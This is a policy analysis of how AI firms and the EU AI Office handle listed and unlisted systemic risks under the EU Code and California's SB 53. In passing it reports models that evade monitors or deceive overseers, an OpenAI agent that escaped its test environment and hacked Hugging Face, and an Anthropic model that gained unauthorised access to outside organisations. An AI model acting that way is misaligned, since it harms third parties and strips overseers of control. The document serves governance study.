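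That finding covers only public benchmarks, and developers also run many private tests. By September 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing whether its models could evade the systems that monitor them. So *Bench-2-CoP* is a good guide to what an outside researcher could check with ready-made tests in 2025, but not to what the largest companies check now.

Both studies are baselines from 2025. In April 2026, the Oxford research initiative that published the mapping released *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), which instead examines the Code's requirement that signatories meet the "state of the art". This standard is likely to be weakest for unlisted risks, because if nobody has developed a good test for a harm, a company can match the best existing practice with very little work.

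### Rules for adding a risk

*Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares five companies' frameworks with the Code's duty to look for risks. The table uses the versions in force when the Institute made the comparison in November 2025. Companies revise these documents often.

| Company and date of framework | Signed the Code's safety chapter | Risk categories | How it looks for new ones |
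|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber offence; AI self-improvement | Risk assessment with outside input; adversarial testing; rewards for people who report flaws |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations under evaluation | No set procedure before release, though adversarial testing may reveal something |
| Meta, July 2025 | No | Cyber offence; chemical and biological weapons | Expert workshops, followed by new assessments if they produce a new catastrophic scenario |
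| xAI, August 2025 | Yes | Malicious use; loss of control | No set procedure |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | CBRN weapons; cyber offence; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | A promise to keep assessing other areas and update the framework |

Meta, the only one of the five that did not sign the Code, described the most specific procedure. Its staff hold workshops with experts to think of new catastrophic outcomes, or new ways known ones could happen, and then design assessments for them. It is unclear whether the workshops have ever added a category, and none of the categories in Meta's framework is unusual. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

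Anthropic consulted experts about highly persuasive models and left persuasion out of its commitments because it concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood." On the five-step yardstick, it named the risk and screened for it but did not go on to the later steps. Its explanation is candid, but a company could say the same of almost any new risk, and a poor understanding of a risk is also a reason to research it further.

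xAI's framework shows how a measure of harm can hide a risk. The company counted catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage, and sexual deepfakes barely register on either scale. The scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok followed four months later. Such images are among the Code's examples, but the model behind Grok's picture editor may have fallen outside the Code, and xAI may have considered the risk in a report to the AI Office. Even so, its public framework had no category that clearly covered them.

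### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an unusually explicit rule for choosing risks. The company follows some capabilities closely as Tracked Categories, which means testing for them before each major release and preparing safeguards for when a model reaches a threshold. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a path by which the capability would lead to severe harm.
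2. **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once it is under way.

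OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's framework, which requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable. OpenAI's main addition is that the risk must be measurable.

A risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, and emotional dependence would probably fail the fifth, because it builds up over months and a developer can often reduce it by changing the model's behaviour. It might also fail the fourth, since some people were already attached to companion chatbots in 2021. Severity is harder to judge. If a chatbot made 100,000 people dependent and one in twenty came to grave harm, the 5,000 people harmed would be within OpenAI's range for severe harm.

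The Code's criteria are less strict, because a risk can be systemic without being fast or irreversible. A company that used OpenAI's five criteria to identify systemic risks would therefore reject some that it should assess under the Code.

OpenAI has a second list, Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. In April 2025 it contained long-range autonomy, hiding capabilities during tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It included neither persuasion nor emotional dependence. OpenAI promised to improve its tests in the listed areas and to review the evidence periodically. This is a sensible way to handle a poorly understood risk, and Anthropic could have done something similar with persuasion.

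### How OpenAI dropped manipulation and brought it back

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risk categories on 15 April 2025. By contrast, the previous month's draft of the Code had kept manipulation as one of only four mandatory risks.

OpenAI said it left persuasion out because the framework covers only severe harms, as the third criterion defines them, and persuasion risks did not meet that definition. It also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society. It pointed to its rules against using its products for political manipulation, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for standards and state laws on labelling AI content.

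A framework that can halt a product launch should probably have a short list of risks, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion elsewhere. But defining severe harm by deaths and dollars settles too easily whether persuasion belongs on the list, because harm to democracy will nearly always look small by that measure. A manipulated election could do great damage without killing anyone, and nobody could put a convincing dollar figure on it.

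OpenAI made two other changes to its categories on the same day. It split "model autonomy" into parts and kept only AI self-improvement as a tracked category, because a sudden acceleration in AI research could be hard to follow and impossible to undo. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list, reasoning that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information and that fissile material is very hard to get. OpenAI based all three changes on its own analysis and did not mention the Code when explaining them.

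OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, restored manipulation as a covered risk. This time the reason was clearly legal, as OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices align with "emerging legal requirements" and named the Code and California's law. The framework covers exactly the Code's four specified risks, in wording that often follows the Code's. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework as well.

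OpenAI has treated the four risks very differently, however:

- For cyber offence, there are three risk tiers. The upper two largely repeat the thresholds from April 2025.
- For CBRN weapons, there are also three tiers, and the upper two again come from the earlier document. They cover only biological and chemical threats.
- For loss of control, the three tiers go beyond the earlier thresholds and cover deception as well as autonomy. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.
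- For harmful manipulation, there are no defined tiers. OpenAI calls its whole approach exploratory.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are a tentative advance. In 2025 the company was only researching whether models could deceive their overseers or undermine safeguards, but a year later it had described what a dangerous level would look like. In the second tier, for example, a model can reliably escape detection across various tests, including those based on its written reasoning. The Code requires tiers for this risk, which is probably one reason for the change, although California's law also covers loss of control.

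Developers have made less progress in assessing manipulation. OpenAI does not yet estimate how likely or severe this risk is, and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for influence operations, which depend on fake accounts and audiences that no laboratory test can reproduce. But the Code requires signatories to evaluate models for all four specified risks and to set measurable tiers. Google DeepMind had already included manipulation in a framework built around capability thresholds, so a developer can at least attempt to set a threshold for it.

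OpenAI's published framework is a summary of the one it must give the AI Office. The summary has no tiers for manipulation, and unless the full version does, OpenAI is not meeting this part of the Code.

OpenAI's description of manipulation also focuses on people who misuse a model for influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Someone writing tests from this description would be unlikely to start with a chatbot that exploits its users' loneliness.

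### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a named category

A company that writes its own thresholds can leave out part of a mandatory risk. The Code lists nuclear and radiological weapons together with chemical and biological ones, but OpenAI has no tier for nuclear or radiological weapons. It says it will continue to research them and consult national security officials.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an independent example of what a framework that follows the Code might look like, has the same gap. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, leaves radiological weapons out of its example tier because it expects them to cause relatively few deaths. It leaves out nuclear weapons on the grounds that AI cannot overcome the difficulty of obtaining the material. METR had no product to protect, so OpenAI's similar choice is probably more than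 an excuse. Still, a developer that lists "CBRN" among its assessed risks may have tested only for chemical and biological weapons.

METR's template treats unlisted risks more thoroughly than OpenAI's governance framework does. The template's imaginary developer follows the Code's search through all five types of risk and publishes, in its report on each model, "the specific risks considered and reasons for including or excluding them". OpenAI makes no such commitment in its framework. It describes a "holistic" assessment based on its own research and outside advice, and presents the four categories as the result.

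OpenAI's definition of systemic risk may help explain why no fifth category appeared. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including those that contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These figures come from the California part of the document and are much lower than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. But the phrase "single incident" fits an explosion or a cyberattack better than a harm that affects many people slowly and separately.

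### Who can change the list

OpenAI lets its Safety Advisory Group, several senior managers and its executive leadership propose changes to the governance framework. Its legal department oversees the process and works with other staff to decide which updates are needed. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI must publish these changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. It reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

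Giving lawyers this role makes sense for a document about legal compliance, but they will look first for changes in the law. A new specified risk in the Code would almost certainly lead to a new category, while a worrying study of an unlisted risk would first have to interest someone who may propose updates. Regulators can contribute too, because OpenAI names the European Commission among the bodies whose feedback it may use in assessing risks. The Preparedness Framework had mentioned only the US government and its partners.

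On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules, OpenAI described its compliance in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). It listed pre-release testing, published reports on its models, outside testers and its two frameworks, and stressed that it had done much of this for years. As an example of adapting to a changing risk, it cited cybersecurity, where it gives vetted defenders access to advanced models. It did not name any risk that it had begun to assess because of the Code.

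This was a short piece of public relations, so the lack of any newly assessed risk in it is only weak evidence that OpenAI hadn't assessed one. But OpenAI wanted to show regulators that the Code worked well with its own practices, and a newly assessed risk would have been a strong example.

### What prompted the other changes

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework, dated 22 September 2025. The timing suggests that the Code prompted the change, since Google had signed it and the duties for the most advanced models had applied since 2 August. Manipulation was also the only one of the Code's four specified risks with no clear place in the earlier version, so adding it meant that Google DeepMind's categories covered all four.

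But according to the Future of Life Institute, the company attributed its choice of risk areas to "early research" into where severe harm was most likely. The institute found no description of a formal method. Both explanations could be true, since a company that had already studied manipulation could easily add the category when a regulator began to expect it. I would give the Code some credit here, though less than for OpenAI's governance framework, where OpenAI itself named the legal requirement.

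In August 2026 OpenAI changed its approach in response to an incident and a test result, which had a much quicker effect than any legal text. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, after an incident involving Hugging Face, the company paused research runs in which its models could execute code or use the internet. It also cites preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber offence, the highest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

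OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever the model used tools, which it estimated took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also applied its strictest security standard to work on Astra, paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Within days, a threshold the company had written 16 months earlier had changed what its researchers could do, and unlisted risks have no threshold that could have this effect.

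OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, describing changes to monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security throughout training. It did not propose adding any new kind of harm. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still listed the same tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### Tests outside the frameworks

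A company may test for risks that its framework doesn't list. The system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models cover several such risks, in chapters separate from the one on its tracked categories. The table lists what those cards and OpenAI's other documents show.

| Unlisted risk | Tests or research | Date | Threshold in a framework | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on a chatbot | Baseline safety tests | October 2025 | None | Update to ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 |
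| Harm to users in mental distress | Conversations with simulated users; MentalHealthBench | By September 2026; October 2026 | None | The same update |
| Harm to users under 18 | Tests of whether answers are safe for them | By September 2026 | None | Training to give safe answers |
| Bad health advice | HealthBench | May 2025 | None | Not specified |
| Bias | Research on fairness in chatbots | By April 2025 | None | Work to prevent bias in products |

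The most extensive work is on mental health. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it was working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. It then consulted more than 170 mental health experts and, on 3 October 2025, updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and direct people to help. According to OpenAI, the update cut the number of responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. Later that month, it published the test results, which compared the updated model with the August version.

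OpenAI named emotional reliance as a risk, tested for it and put safeguards in place, but it has not set a threshold, such as how many dependent users would be too many or what test result would delay a model's release. This leaves OpenAI free to choose a sensible response to whatever it finds, or not to respond at all.

The tests have kept changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 3 September, describes mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad responses. Two later OpenAI documents include a further test, MentalHealthBench: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 26 October. But simulated users can't show how months of conversation affect a real person.

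In OpenAI's Astra card, the section on simulated mental health conversations fits on page 19, while the chapter on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning and behaviour runs for about 28 pages. Oversight is part of a specified risk and mental health is not, so this difference is consistent with the worry that a list draws effort away from the risks it omits. However, page counts are a crude measure of effort, and Astra's cyber capabilities were an urgent reason to study monitoring.

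There is less visible evidence that developers have assessed bias. In April 2025 OpenAI described preventing bias in its products as continuing work and linked to its research on fairness. Bias does not appear in any heading in the first nine chapters of the Astra card, although other tests may cover it. Critics wanted bias back on the Code's mandatory list more than any other risk.

Some new tests address behaviour that nobody would have thought to check a few years ago but that still belongs to a specified risk. OpenAI tested whether Astra would look for messages from other AI agents and respond to them without being told to. METR's template, which draws mainly on the Code, already includes collusion between AI systems among the tendencies to consider. Loss of control is a broad category and has so far covered many surprises of this sort, which reduces the need for an open-ended clause.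 Its breadth does not help with harms, such as dependence, that build up in ordinary use by people with no bad intentions.

### Whether the Code prompted the mental health tests

The timing is consistent with the Code having prompted these tests but does not show that it did. The Code's drafters added public mental health to the examples in July 2025, and OpenAI introduced its tests of emotional reliance in October. MentalHealthBench appeared in the system cards about six weeks after the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information.

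OpenAI gave a different reason for the first tests: it was following up on what it had said at the launch of GPT-5. It was already studying how its models affected users' emotional well-being in April 2025, before the Code was final, and cited that work when it explained why persuasion no longer needed a tracked category. A company whose chatbot talks to people in distress every day has good reasons to test this even without a law. The drafters of the Code were probably responding to the same public worries.

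On present evidence, these tests therefore don't count towards the Code's open-ended clause. That could change if OpenAI's unpublished reports show that it used these existing tests for a new purpose under the Code, to decide whether harm to mental health was a systemic risk of a particular model.

### What unpublished Model Reports may contain

OpenAI records the results of its assessments in the Model Reports it prepares for the AI Office, and publishes details in system cards. Since the Code requires each report to describe the search for unlisted risks, the Office should have some account of why OpenAI ended up with only four categories. It should have similar accounts from Anthropic, Google and xAI of how they arrived at theirs.

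Outsiders can't judge how thorough those searches were, because a company can publish the same framework whether it rejected a risk after months of work or never considered it.

Regular updates may not add much. OpenAI considers the six-monthly update of a report unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception could matter a lot at the current pace, since OpenAI published the four system cards from the autumn of 2026 within 11 weeks, with the last two gaps about three weeks each.

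Each new model that falls under the Code needs its own assessment, so frequent releases should mean frequent searches for new risks. But if a three-month trial of emotional dependence had begun with Astra in early September, it would have ended in early December, after OpenAI had published three more cards. The company could still use the results for its next model, but someone would have to start the trial without a release date to justify it, and neither of OpenAI's frameworks makes anyone responsible for doing that.

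## What the AI Office has asked about since the Code took effect

The AI Office's formal questions have mainly been about loss of control and cyber offence, two of the Code's four specified risks. It has given unlisted risks more attention in its preparatory work, hiring contractors to build tests for "sociotechnical" risks and seeking outside advice on AI companions in November 2026. Published accounts of its requests and meetings don't mention it telling signatories to consider any particular unlisted risk.

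| Date (2026) | Who took part or received questions | Subject | Risks concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Signatories | Industry forecasts; scenarios for harmful manipulation | The specified risks |
| 17 July | Signatories | Evidence from real-world use; responses to competitors' unsafe models | Any systemic risk |
| 24 August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluators, monitoring of use | No single risk, though the security questions bear on loss of control |
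| By 9 October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Cyberattacks by their models | Cyber offence; loss of control |
| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | All escapes from test environments; models that are harder to monitor | Loss of control |

### The Signatory Taskforce

In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, discussed industry forecasts and a proposed format for them, which covered the specified risks. The forecasts probably relate to developers' duty under the Code to estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far. Developers may use joint forecasts for this, and a common format would make their estimates easier to compare.

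This format understandably leaves out unlisted risks, because a developer can't forecast when a model will reach a tier that nobody has defined. But it gives companies a regular reason to think about next year's cyber capabilities and no similar reason to ask whether next year's voice companions will make more people dependent on them.

The same meeting discussed how to define scenarios for harmful manipulation, which could also affect unlisted risks. If the agreed scenarios include a chatbot that exploits lonely users to sell subscriptions, developers will have to assess part of the problem of emotional dependence under a specified risk. Emotional dependence remains an unlisted risk if the scenarios cover only coordinated influence campaigns, as OpenAI's framework does.

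At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office explained how developers could supplement pre-release tests for systemic risks with information about a released model's use and behaviour, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This information could also reveal unlisted harms, but only if developers look for them. For example, a system built to detect hacking attempts will not identify users who talk to a chatbot for six hours a day.

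Members also discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some developers' safety frameworks. These clauses cover what a developer may do if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model, such as going ahead with a more capable model of its own. CADE reports that the Office wanted companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Companies would be tempted to argue that one more dangerous product adds little danger when the risk is something like dependence, because so many companion apps already exist. The Office's caution would be just as useful there, but a company that rejects dependence as a risk at the start never needs the clause.

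### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In an interview two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commission vice-president Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, a separate duty unrelated to systemic risk.

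The safety questions dealt with how companies manage risk in general:

- how they protect a model from theft, whether by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

In October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

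Only the security questions are about particular dangers. Answers about outside evaluators and monitoring could concern any risk, including unlisted ones. For example, a company could answer the question about how it monitors use by saying that it tracks signs of emotional distress, or by describing only its systems for catching hackers.

The Office may have asked more than Virkkunen described. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The Office could therefore have asked how each company decided which risks were systemic, but neither Mätzler nor Euractiv reports that it did.

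According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a formal request can receive a second, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or require specific measures, and it can fine companies up to 3% of annual turnover for breaking the rules. The Office could use these powers to obtain a developer's list of rejected risks.

The AI Office has also opened other channels, and Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on a model to report problems. The Office could use these to learn of harms that a developer's own assessment missed. For example, an employee could report that managers had dismissed a worrying study of dependence, or a companion app company could report that users became more attached after an update to the underlying model.

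### The questions about escaped models

The AI Office's questions became much more specific after two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient.

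In November the Office asked further questions, with input from the Scientific Panel, about every instance in which a model had breached containment and whether the EU was affected. The European Commission says it also asked what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, the Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

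The question about monitoring concerns a fairly new danger, but that danger falls under loss of control, so the Office did not need the open-ended clause to ask about it.

The main legal uncertainty is when the duties apply. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape the laboratory. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

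A formal case on those grounds could matter for unlisted risks too. If the Commission had to decide how carefully a company should have looked for the risk of an escape, its reasoning might also apply to a company that had barely looked for risks to mental health. But if the research exemption protects the companies, the Office will have less power to question what developers do before release, when they decide which risks to assess.

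### What the Office is preparing to test

A tender for technical help with enforcement is the clearest evidence that the Office looks beyond the Code's four specified risks. The European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Four match the specified risks, a fifth covers "sociotechnical risks", and the sixth is for software and methods to test AI agents on any risk.

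The lots on risks involve broadly the same tasks but vary in scope. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could happen, write scenarios and propose thresholds. They build new tests that only the Commission can see, adapt existing public ones, and write a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing the risk. They also brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and sources of risk. For harder questions, the Office can order adversarial testing or uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful.

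This is a lot of progress on paper for an unlisted risk. Developers have set no thresholds for emotional dependence or bias in the frameworks examined so far, but the Office is paying for draft thresholds for a group of risks that probably includes both. The private tests would also let the Office check a developer's decision to reject a risk without relying on the developer's evidence.

Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) announced that the consultancy had won the sociotechnical work, which runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Technopolis promises risk models, tests, a "technical compliance toolkit" and regular monitoring reports. The announcement does not state which harms count as sociotechnical. One partner, Algorithm Audit, is a Dutch non-profit known for its work on biased algorithms, which suggests that discrimination will be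 among them.

The lot covers many different harms, though. Discrimination, privacy and mental health may have to share a single contract, while chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have their own. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes adversarial tests of how far models help people who want to build these weapons. A test for biased answers is little use for measuring loneliness, so the contractors on the shared lot will have to choose which harms to study first.

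The Office's earlier plans listed these risks separately. BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks* describes an evaluation workshop from when experts were still drafting the Code. Its programme included discrimination, privacy infringements, disinformation and major accidents alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, with a further category for other systemic risks. The tender uses one heading for most of the risks that the Code's drafters later removed from the mandatory list.

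The sociotechnical lot is probably due to the AI Act's broad definition of systemic risk rather than the Code's open-ended clause. The tender notice describes the August 2025 duties as still in the future, so officials wrote it before any signatory had used the clause. They based the tender on the Act's articles on monitoring and evaluation, which let the Office investigate systemic risks without limiting it to four.

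The Office has focused less on new kinds of harm in its practical testing and its 2026 workshops. In July 2025, it helped run cybersecurity tests of AI agents in an international exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). A workshop on 15 July 2026, with experts from 19 organisations, was about who should evaluate models. The Office proposed a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

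Such a score could affect which risks get tested. The Office wants evaluators with subject expertise and skill in assessing systemic risks. A team that has spent three years testing models for hacking ability can easily show both. A group of psychiatrists who study companion chatbots may have the expertise but no record of evaluating frontier models, and a scoring system that weights past evaluations too heavily would exclude them.

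A workshop on embedded evaluations, planned for January 2027, is more promising. In these evaluations, outside experts work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office asks which systemic risks this method suits best, and how evaluators could widen an assessment once it is under way. Evaluators with access to incident records and internal staff might learn that a company had noticed a problem and set it aside. If their contract lets them follow it up, they could assess a risk that neither the Code nor the company had named. These are only questions for discussion so far, and a company would have to agree to let the evaluators in.

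### Guidance and the interest in AI companions

The AI Office may have privately used Measure 2.1 to make signatories consider an unlisted risk, such as emotional dependence. Its public guidance on the safety chapter has covered other topics, such as who manages risk inside a company, which was the subject of the European Commission's October 2026 report.

The Office is at least considering AI companions. On 16 November it presented the Advisory Forum with possible topics for advice, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents in small groups, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Of the Office's recent activities, this discussion is the most closely related to emotional dependence. But the Forum advises on the whole AI Act, so its advice on companions could be used in the next review of the high-risk list or in guidance on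 existing bans. Signatories can easily ignore the subject unless the Office publishes or sends them something about it.

### A sensible start, or a pattern that lasts

A new regulator has good reasons to begin with the specified risks. Every signatory has accepted that these risks are systemic, so the Office can ask how a company manages them without first winning an argument over Article 3(65). It already faces one serious legal dispute, over the research exemption. The incidents were also real attacks on outside organisations, and the Office would have been negligent to set them aside while it studied companion apps.

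The Office still has much to do on the listed risks. For instance, OpenAI's public framework still has no tiers for manipulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics have attacked the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Outside pressure is also mostly about listed risks. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called on EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, basing their case on cyberattack capabilities and loss of control.

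Even so, the Office's early choices may shape what companies think is enough. The Code leaves room for this. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, observed that the final text dropped much of the detail on risk frameworks, and that the Commission might be hoping companies would agree on what to include. The taskforce is an obvious place for them to do so. Mätzler already treats the August requests as a guide to what the Office expects. A compliance team that has answered several rounds of questions about containment, and none about mental health, will reasonably assign its next hire to containment.

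The reasons for starting with the four agreed risks explain the Office's record in 2026 better than a lack of interest in other risks does. By early December, the Office had had enforcement powers for only four months, and an emergency had taken up much of that time. It had also commissioned the sociotechnical work before it had those powers, which a regulator interested only in the four risks would not have done.

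That explanation will weaken over time, because the contractors have until the end of 2028 to finish and companies will settle into habits well before then. The Office could easily prevent much of this by using its next formal request to also ask each developer which unlisted risks it considered and why it rejected them. Companies that followed Measure 2.1 properly should have the answer on file.

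## California's frontier AI law: a fixed definition of catastrophic risk

California's frontier AI law has no open-ended clause. Developers must assess "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to three kinds of behaviour by a model, and no official can add a fourth. Several companies are subject to both this law and the EU Code, so their documents offer a rough test of whether the Code's open-ended duty leads companies to identify additional risks. The only additional risk publicly visible so far is harmful manipulation, which is already on the Code's mandatory list.

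Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

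### What counts as a catastrophic risk

According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to either:

- more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured; or
- property damage or losses above $1 billion.

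The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

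The law excludes some risks. It doesn't count information from a model if that information is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also doesn't count lawful activity by the federal government, or harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage.

The law seems to count deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 41 would meet its casualty threshold. Summaries of the law often mention only the deaths.

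The definition has no residual category for other dangers of similar size. The third item is broad because it covers any way a model evades control, whatever the model does next, so an accident that nobody had imagined could qualify. But emotional dependence on a chatbot would not qualify, even if it affected 100,000 people, because there would be no single incident and a chatbot that keeps someone company is doing none of the three listed things.

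The definition also covers cyberattacks more narrowly than the Code does. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital is supervising the model, so the attack seems to fall outside the second item. The Code's definition of cyber offence covers models that make such attacks easier for people.

Legislators had heard about many of the harms that the definition leaves out. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) discussed chatbots that form intimate bonds with users and could then sway their opinions, job losses, and the danger of whole sectors relying on a few flawed models. The committee reported that the bill's sponsors had narrowed it to address opposition, including by refining definitions and adding exemptions. However, another change broadened the definition by lowering the threshold for deaths,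 which had been 100 in July 2025, according to an earlier analysis by the committee.

### What the yearly review can change

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". If the department learned of a new way for AI to kill thousands of people, it could recommend that the law cover more models or companies, but the statute does not require it to recommend adding the new danger to the definition of catastrophic risk.

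The criteria for the review also concern which companies the law covers. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, comments from outsiders, and how simple a definition is to apply. It must also consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether others can verify this. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick presents the review as a guard against "scope creep", because more developers will cross the computing threshold as technology advances. The first recommendations could therefore reduce the number of companies that must assess any risks.

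To prepare, the California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form until the end of May 2026. The form had a field for each of the three definitions and another for optional input, where respondents could have raised a missing risk. The department had filed no report by August 2026, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

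The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change the law. SB 53 was signed in September and took effect in January, so on a similar timetable a recommendation made at the start of 2027 might apply from January 2028.

An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final version, the department can only recommend changes. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state board update which models it covered. Neither the Attorney General nor the board could have used these powers to add new kinds of harm.

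When asked about gaps in the law, Newsom's spokesperson told *Mission Local*, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Legislature can amend any statute, but the update procedure in SB 53 deals with the size of models and companies, and no one has a duty to report on new threats that the definition misses.

### Whether companies assess more for the EU

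On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, its plan for complying with SB 53. It was the first major AI company to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is a single document written for both regimes.

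| Risk | California's definition | EU Code | Anthropic's description of its California framework | OpenAI's joint framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Covered | Mandatory | Included | Included, but with no nuclear or radiological tier |
| Cyber offence | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight | Mandatory | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Covered as evading control | Mandatory | Included, with sabotage | Included |
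| Harmful manipulation | Not covered as such | Mandatory | Not named | Included, but with no tiers |
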